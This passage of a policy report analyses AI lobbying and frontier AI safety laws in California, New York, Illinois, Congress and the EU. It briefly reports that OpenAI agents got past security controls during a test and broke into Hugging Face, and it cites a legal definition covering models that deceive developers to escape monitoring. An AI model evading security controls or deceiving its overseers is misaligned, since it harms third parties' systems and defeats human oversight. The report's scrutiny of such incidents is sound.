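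Trade groups fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) contrasts this with New York, where it says negotiators removed an audit requirement amid heavy industry influence. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
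|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; faster if lives are at risk |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes, with extra duties on internal reporting |
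| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties a year later |

### A year of SB 53

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 was meant to produce evidence that legislators could use to write better rules. Because companies know most about their models, the law lets them design their own safety practices. They disclose how those practices work, and the government checks what they say.

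The Carnegie group considers the law a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have built on it. It also wants California to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. One now works for California's emergency office, one for OpenAI and one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for Anthropic. Cuéllar had also helped lead the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and that report heavily influenced SB 53. These moves are examples of the revolving door, but they aren't evidence that anyone was lenient.

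The clearest failure so far is in incident reporting. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got past security controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, states that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The doubt comes from the law's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring count only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

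The reports companies make to the state are exempt from public records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't easily check what companies reported, and much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure.

California began adding outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent bodies to assess models (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The laws don't yet require anyone to undergo an audit, and the registry need not be fully running until 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

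On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a much stronger bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Companies would have to assess catastrophic risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would cover the events of the summer. The emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft federal law could conflict with parts of the bill, according to the same article.

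AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) supports it but expects critics to say that rules for frontier companies protect those companies from competition. He answers that the bill would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because it restricts them and leaves smaller rivals mostly alone. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bill, but that doesn't commit their employers to supporting it.

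### Did the cuts gut these laws or make them possible?

Critics can argue that lobbying removed the provisions that mattered. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made some releases illegal, but a company that follows its own plan can comply with the laws that replaced them, even if the plan is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls "mere transparency" insufficient, given the growing evidence that models could help novices build weapons. New York is the best evidence for this view, because the governor replaced most of the stronger text after both chambers had passed it.

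The argument for the cuts is that they gave the United States its first enforceable rules for frontier developers. Before SB 53, no state frontier law punished a company for ignoring its published safety plan. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Newsom had also vetoed a bill that kept the duty of care, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been another year without a law.

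Whether the cuts were necessary depends mostly on what the governors would have signed. Newsom's veto suggests that a duty of care could not have become law in California in 2024. Hochul's position is harder to judge because she never had to carry out her reported threat. An audit requirement was clearly possible by 2026, since Illinois passed one with no votes against it in the House. But Illinois legislators had a model that two larger states had already adopted and the support of two leading developers.

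Companies plainly sought weaker bills, and they probably caused part of the weakening in New York. That looks like weak capture on Carpenter and Moss's scale, because the laws cost large developers little and still produce some useful information. The weakening would do much more harm if the first laws became a reason not to pass stronger ones. So far the opposite has happened in California, where AB 1 would amend SB 53 to bring back outside scrutiny and a power to halt dangerous models. Legislators have not yet voted on it, and companies have only begun to respond.

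## Why has Congress passed no general AI safety law?

Members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, according to a count cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Congress has passed narrow laws such as the Take It Down Act, but none that requires frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks, as laws in California, New York and Illinois do.

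The White House opposed binding rules, and the parties couldn't agree on whether a federal law should override state ones. These obstacles might well have been enough to stop a bill on their own. The industry's money, which many critics blame, probably contributed too.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spends the most on federal lobbying, with $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The AI developers spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts second-quarter spending at $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for the chipmaker Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Four years earlier, none of the three had a federal lobbyist. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of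 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO and Issue One evidently count differently. POGO's growth figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million.

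Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and 324 in the second (Issue One), more than one for every two members of Congress. Most of them work for the older companies, which also lobby on antitrust, privacy and child safety, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were working on an AI safety bill.

The best-known figure for total AI lobbying comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure includes some unrelated lobbying, because a filing that mentions AI alongside five other subjects counts in full and the search terms included "robotics" and "big data". It also leaves out the work of companies' own staff lobbyists.

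Lobbying money also comes from groups that want opposite things. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI companies from training on music without permission, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A society of composers and publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that over 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026.

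Even the AI developers' lobbying is only partly about safety rules. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, military procurement and health care as well as safety standards, and OpenAI lobbied on copyright and cloud computing. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline. The company would have had good reason to hire lobbyists that summer even if Congress had been considering no AI bills.

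These lobbying budgets are tiny compared with what is at stake, as were those in Kang's study of energy policy. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth roughly $1 trillion in September. For a company of that size, $2 million of lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the company's value by 0.0002 percent.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Companies can't donate to federal candidates, but they and their executives can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that campaign without coordinating with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical report by an advocacy group.

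The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). It supports candidates of either party who want a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

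Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and says it supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went towards elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, was spent for and against Alex Bores in one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores is the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Rogelberg gives a higher total for the race, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, perhaps because that $27 million includes spending by safety groups outside the two networks.

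Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI regulation, so Leading the Future's campaign did not defeat the policy. It may not have caused Bores's loss either, since Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might expect that leading a push for regulation would bring attack advertisements, but also $19 million of support.

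AI groups mostly avoided the close contests in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to them, according to Sledge's analysis. Most of the Republicans they backed in these contests lost, as did their biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, an interested party, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

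The widely quoted $250 million in election spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries was mostly crypto money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that about $170 million of the total came from crypto, and that three defeats alone cost the crypto industry $58.6 million.

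It is also unclear how many candidates lost because of AI. Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly attributes to anger about data centres. But it was a bad year for Republicans, and those backed by AI money could have lost for many other reasons. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters.

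The results came too late to affect what Congress did in 2025 and most of 2026. Until November, legislators could see only that the industry had a lot of money and was willing to use it. Fear that the industry would fund an opponent could influence them much as Kalla and Broockman thought the hope of a donation does, and that influence would not appear in the spending records.

### Two attempts to override state laws

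The first big federal fight over AI was about stopping states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without offering any federal safety rules in exchange. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. To fit the rules for budget bills, the Senate's version instead would have denied some federal broadband money to states that enforced such laws.

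Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for the moratorium, while Amodei, 17 Republican governors and most of the country's attorneys general publicly opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

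The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Cruz voted with the majority once their deal had collapsed. Still, lobbyists with some of the biggest budgets in Washington had failed to win 50 votes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how Republicans tried in November to stop states from enforcing AI laws by adding a provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. That attempt also failed, and NOTUS attributes both failures to opposition from members of both parties.

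President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also told his advisers to draft federal legislation to preempt those laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but it can direct the government's lawyers to challenge one. Four months after the order, the department joined xAI's case against Colorado.

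Large companies wanted Congress to avoid imposing new duties on them and to override state AI laws. Veto points helped them with the first goal but hindered the second, because overriding the states requires a new federal law, which opponents can use the same veto points to block. By the end of 2025, the companies had achieved only the first goal.

### The bills of 2026

The next proposal offered federal safety requirements in return for preemption. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Leading developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, compared with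 once under the Illinois law.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, members introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

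As with the 2022 privacy bill, a Democrat who trusted the states more than Congress could reasonably oppose the draft. The three-year freeze would have taken effect even if federal officials enforced the new rules poorly, and AI can change a lot in that time.

The Senate was working on a stronger bill, which John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz was negotiating too. In September, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were considering a duty of care. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

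Newsom had vetoed these provisions in California, and Hochul had removed them in New York. They came up again because the risks had become harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September several heads of leading laboratories called for slower development.

The talks failed anyway. By September 11 the negotiators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the committee would not act before the vote. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and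 the start of the new Congress.

That same day, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board, and the White House announced an agreement with AI companies instead of a law.

Other members had their own bills. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As of mid-September, no bill had enough support to reach the floor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

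| Proposal | What it would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Preemption in the defence bill, 2025 | Limited state AI laws | Left out of the final bill |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Public safety frameworks and audits; froze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it |
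| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks, 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; preemption | Stalled in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department programme to test advanced models | Too little support by September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | "Kill switch" for powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns | Too little support by September |
| AI Safety Board bill, 2026 | Created a safety board | Blocked on September 29 |

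House members were still making plans for AI legislation in November, but in early December there was no general AI safety law.

### How much of this did lobbying cause?

Even without lobbying, the White House's opposition would have been a serious obstacle to a safety bill. In September Trump, who could have vetoed one, called concerns about AI wiping out humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The speaker, Mike Johnson, who could keep a bill off the House floor, took a similar position. He said of AI companies, "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium on developing AI would make the United States lose its lead over China.

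The industry may have influenced Trump's position. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports the president, according to Bloomberg Government. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, advises Trump, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House council on AI. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early donations to Trump brought clear "returns" in policy.

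However, the same administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and delayed the release of an OpenAI model, so an OpenAI executive's donations to the president did not protect the company from interference. Trump seems to object more to limits set by Congress than to limits he can set himself. His post also boasted of the government's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A donor may have strengthened this view, but a president would probably prefer to keep such power himself even without lobbying.

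Preemption was the other main obstacle, and it could have produced a deadlock without anyone acting in bad faith. Consider a company that most wants a single national rule, and an advocate who most wants strict rules. They might rank the possible results as follows:

| Result | Company | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak federal law that overrides the states | First | Third |
| No federal law | Second | Second |
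| Strong federal law that leaves the states free | Third | First |

Both sides would rather have no federal law than the law the other side wants. If each has enough allies to block a bill, nothing passes, even though both can truthfully say they want federal regulation. Each side has enough allies in the Senate, because Republicans hold 53 seats and need at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes.

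A strong federal law that overrides the states might satisfy both, and the Senate negotiators were attempting something like it. But agreeing on what counts as strong is hard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. The Republican Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the 2025 moratorium, rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax" but thought the industry should write the first rules itself.

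Lobbying may have mattered most in making preemption one of the conditions for passing any bill. Leading the Future openly required it in exchange for support, and a Republican who had agreed to safety rules without it would have risked an expensive primary. But Republicans had also sought preemption in the privacy bills, years before AI super PACs existed, and many sincerely believe that a national market should have one set of rules. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium suggests that the companies could sustain the demand for preemption but couldn't get it enacted.

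Elections made agreement harder too. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Bloomberg Government that in a midterm year legislators avoid sweeping bills that could "hand the other side a perceived victory". By September, Democrats could also hope to win a majority and then write a stronger bill. The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, blamed the short timetable and other priorities. The Senate did have only a few working weeks left, although politicians often give that excuse for a bill they dislike.

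Leading developers were asking for rules while Congress did nothing, which also weakens the lobbying explanation. Amodei followed the September call for slower development with detailed proposals for legislation. By June, super PACs favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to figures in Rogelberg's article. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about the super PACs, at least in the primaries, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

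Johnson told the laboratories that if they wanted to slow down, they should. He evidently wasn't following their advice, but he may have listened to other parts of the industry, since chipmakers, investors and social media companies may not want what Anthropic wants. A company can also ask for regulation in general while its lobbyists oppose each particular bill, and federal filings would not show that it was doing both.

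The veto points give the lobbying explanation some support, since opponents of a safety law needed only to prevent agreement until time ran out. But the Senate talks don't fit the usual story well, in which a lobbyist persuades a committee chair or a party leader to block a bill, because the chair, Cruz, was negotiating this bill and the majority leader was one of its authors. If lobbying stopped it, it was probably by making the negotiators' disagreements harder to resolve.

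There are signs that companies had the access to do that, though they don't show that anyone changed a clause. In mid-September, when the senators had not yet released their draft, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters what it contained, so at least one lobbyist knew the terms before the public did. Companies and groups they fund also pay for trips on which congressional staff meet AI developers. Aides can learn a lot about the technology on these trips, but they hear mostly from people the sponsor chose.

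Issue One, which campaigns against the technology industry's influence, says that Meta privately tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry complete immunity from claims about children's safety and privacy. The clause, it says, would have ended thousands of lawsuits. Its analysis gives no source for the claim about Meta. If the claim is true, it shows that a company can try to completely change a bill's effect through private negotiation. Researchers would need the successive drafts of the Senate AI bill to look for similar attempts there.

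The next Congress will give a better test of what has blocked a safety law. Democrats will control the committees and the floor schedule in both chambers, and the super PACs will be less frightening after their losses. If fear of the industry's money was the main obstacle, a safety bill should have a much better chance. If the main obstacles were Trump and preemption, its chances may not improve much, because Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump will still be able to veto the bill.

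## Does lobbying shape technology law less in the European Union?

Companies find it harder to stop a technology law in the European Union than in the US Congress. Since 2016 the EU has adopted a general privacy law, a competition law for the largest platforms and a general AI law, while Congress has passed no equivalents. Lobbying has had more effect on what the European laws contain than on whether they pass. Enforcement has often been slow, and since 2025 the US government has threatened tariffs in response to enforcement.

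### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal and must agree on the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

The EU's legislative process has fewer veto points than the American one. The Council normally needs 15 governments that represent 65 percent of the EU's population, and the Parliament needs a majority. No single member can hold up a law by objecting, and no president can veto it. A proposal also doesn't lapse after two years. In the University of Virginia's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*, the political scientist Christine Mahoney says that when the Commission proposes a policy, "it almost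 always becomes law".

Lobbyists therefore have a strong reason to reach the Commission before it publishes anything. A provision that the Commission leaves out of its draft never appears in a public text, so researchers can't count it as a cut. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. At the same time, the Commission gave up on a proposed law on the privacy of electronic communications after eight years of deadlock.

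Preemption causes less trouble in the EU than in the United States. An EU regulation usually replaces national rules on the same subject, which gives companies the single rulebook they want from Congress. National governments accept this partly because they vote on the regulation in the Council. American state governments have no vote in Congress, so California could only lobby against the 2022 privacy bill.

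Private campaign money matters less too. Commissioners don't run for election to their posts. Members of the Parliament usually stand on party lists under national rules. France, for example, bans corporate donations, while Germany allows them without a limit. European-level parties may accept no more than €18,000 a year from one donor, and Brussels has nothing like American super PACs. But lobbyists can still offer facts, future jobs and draft amendments.

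### Who discloses more?

Lobbyists in Brussels use the EU's transparency register to declare their yearly budgets, their staff and the laws they work on. No law requires them to register, but they must do so before meeting commissioners or senior Commission officials. The worst penalty for a false entry is removal from the register. In the United States, breaking the disclosure law can lead to a fine of up to $200,000, and in corrupt cases to prison.

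*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data". Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They judged at least 16 of the 189 corporate budgets of €1 million or more to be implausibly high, and they suspect that some large trade associations declare too little.

The EU is more open than the US about meetings with lobbyists. The Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, and members of the Parliament must publish theirs. Anyone can also request the Commission's records, whereas the American freedom of information law doesn't cover Congress. Lobbying is therefore easier to document in Brussels than in Washington, which may make it look more common in Brussels, relative to Washington, than it is.

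### What technology companies spend in Brussels

The best-known figure for the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying is €151 million a year, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the register in October 2025. It covers 733 companies and associations, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the two groups' earlier totals as €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023.

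Their 2026 report has a lower figure, €73 million, but only because it covers just the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million. Those 23 declared 58 percent more than the biggest technology spenders did in 2020, and more than the biggest spenders in finance (€67 million) or energy (€52 million). Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

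Meta spends more on lobbying in Washington than in the European Union. Its Washington lobbying cost $26.29 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The comparison is rough because the US and EU systems count different things.

Access is also unequal. According to a count cited by LobbyControl, companies had 40 percent of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners' staff and business associations had 29 percent. Non-governmental organisations had 16 percent, down from 22 percent under the previous Commission.

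### Do businesses win less often in Brussels?

Few studies directly compare lobbying in Washington and Brussels. Woll (2012) notes that research on American and European lobbying developed in relative isolation. The main exception is *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney, 2007). Mahoney interviewed 149 lobbyists about a random sample of 47 issues in the two capitals and compared what each lobbyist had wanted with what happened.

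Lobbying fights in Washington more often ended with one side, usually business, winning outright, while more lobbyists in Brussels got part of what they wanted. Mahoney attributes this difference partly to American elections, in which legislators depend on private donors. Lobbyists in both capitals did worse on large, prominent issues. A reviewer of her book, *Brussels Versus the Beltway*, concluded that the two systems "are not as different as is commonly believed".

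Coalitions seem to matter more than the resources of any one lobbyist. In *The contextual nature of lobbying*, Klüver (2011) studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 Commission proposals. She used software to compare the wording of the groups' submissions with the Commission's plans and the final policy, to see whether the text had moved towards each group. Groups did better when their side was larger, while a group's own characteristics had no systematic effect. Her book, *Lobbying in the European Union*, attributes this to the information, public support and economic power that a whole side can offer officials.

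Klüver's finding resembles that of Baumgartner and colleagues in Washington, where rich and poor groups often shared a side. It also means a company's own budget does not reliably indicate its influence. Meta seems to understand that allies matter. In September 2024 it coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", supposedly from European businesses, but LobbyControl reports that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, took its money or were close partners.

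*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) provides the strongest evidence that business often loses. It records the positions of more than 1,000 organisations on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Businesses were less successful overall than citizen groups, but they did better when few groups disagreed or when the Parliament had a limited role.

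But a group can succeed, in the sense that a law ends up close to its position, without having influenced the law. Suppose that on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, businesses want a rule at 0, citizen groups want 100, and the Commission proposes 80. After heavy lobbying, the law ends up at 60. The citizen groups look more successful because the law is 40 points from their position and 60 from the businesses' position. Yet the businesses may have moved it by 20 points and the citizen groups by none.

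All these studies predate the EU's big technology laws, so the laws' own histories are better evidence of what technology lobbying achieves.

### The privacy law

The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, and members of the Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments. In 2013 the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and a group of journalists launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared the amendments with lobbyists' papers. It showed that members had copied passages word for word from companies and associations, including Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. Some members had also copied from digital rights groups.

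Copied text proves who wrote an amendment, but members can submit amendments easily, and most amendments fail. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large technology companies, which made weakening the proposed data protection law much harder to defend. The Parliament approved a strong version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10.

The final law of 2016 allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, twice what the Commission had proposed. It also lets people sue for compensation, the provision that has repeatedly stalled American privacy bills. Companies kept a broad right to use data without consent for their "legitimate interests", though the previous law had a similar one.

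Enforcement has been much weaker than the law's text. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads most cross-border cases. For Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and several others, that country is Ireland. This spares companies from dealing with 27 regulators that may disagree, but it makes one small country's regulator responsible for much of the industry.

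Schrems's organisation filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect in May 2018. The Irish regulator decided them more than four years later. Its draft decision had accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million, but a board of European regulators overruled it, and Facebook's fine rose to €210 million. In 2023 the board also made the Irish regulator fine Meta €1.2 billion in another case.

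It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to the delay. Ireland depends heavily on these companies for jobs and tax revenue, and might have treated them gently even without any lobbying. The regulator was also short of staff at first, and had to write decisions that would survive appeals by very good lawyers. In 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners, which at least gave critics another reason to distrust the regulator. The EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases the same year.

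### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from favouring their own services, as the failed American antitrust bill would have done. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020. A leaked plan from that autumn showed that Google intended to mobilise American officials and divide the Commission over the EU's new digital rules. The Parliament nevertheless approved the Act in July 2022 by 588 votes to 11.

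Legislators weakened some parts of the proposal and strengthened others. They raised the size a company must reach before the law applies, but they also required the biggest messaging services to work with smaller ones. They kept the ban on self-preferencing.

Companies and the US government then turned their attention to how the Act was enforced. In February 2025, according to LobbyControl, the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would ask for President Trump's help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. Two months later the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. In March 2026, LobbyControl says, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine for Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

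The Commission fined Google €890 million on July 23 for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Two days earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted a trade investigation into the Act. The day after the fine, Trump promised an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He also threatened high tariffs.

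South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) notes that the penalties were the largest total for one company under the Act. But they came to about a quarter of 1 percent of the more than $400 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025, and the Act allows up to 10 percent. The order to change its conduct may cost Google more. The Commission gave it 60 days to comply, and The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) says Google will probably avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress.

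If the reports about March are right, American pressure probably delayed the Google decision. It may also have kept the fine small, but it didn't stop the decision. Companies had asked for that pressure, but Trump has his own reasons to threaten tariffs, so their lobbying may have made little difference to what he did.

### The AI Act and OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned a few uses of AI and put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. As legislators debated how to cover these models, some proposed treating them as high-risk.

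OpenAI opposed that idea in a seven-page paper sent to officials in September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the paper the following June, after TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation. He had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but had since withdrawn the threat.

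The paper argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company made several requests:

- It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if they generated content that people could mistake for human work. The Parliament's version of June 2023 left the amendment out.
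- It wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description. Legislators later added an exemption for systems that have no material effect on a decision.
- It wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

A digital rights campaigner told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI's intent is clear, and the text changed in the way it wanted. But Microsoft and Google had been making the same argument, so OpenAI's contribution may have been small. The argument also has merit. If every general-purpose model were classified as high-risk, a model used to write birthday cards would have to meet the same requirements as software for rejecting job applicants.

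The Parliament's version also created a separate category for "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted material. These duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems but heavier than anything the Commission's 2021 proposal had required for these models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had convinced many legislators that they needed such rules. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category.

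### Three governments object

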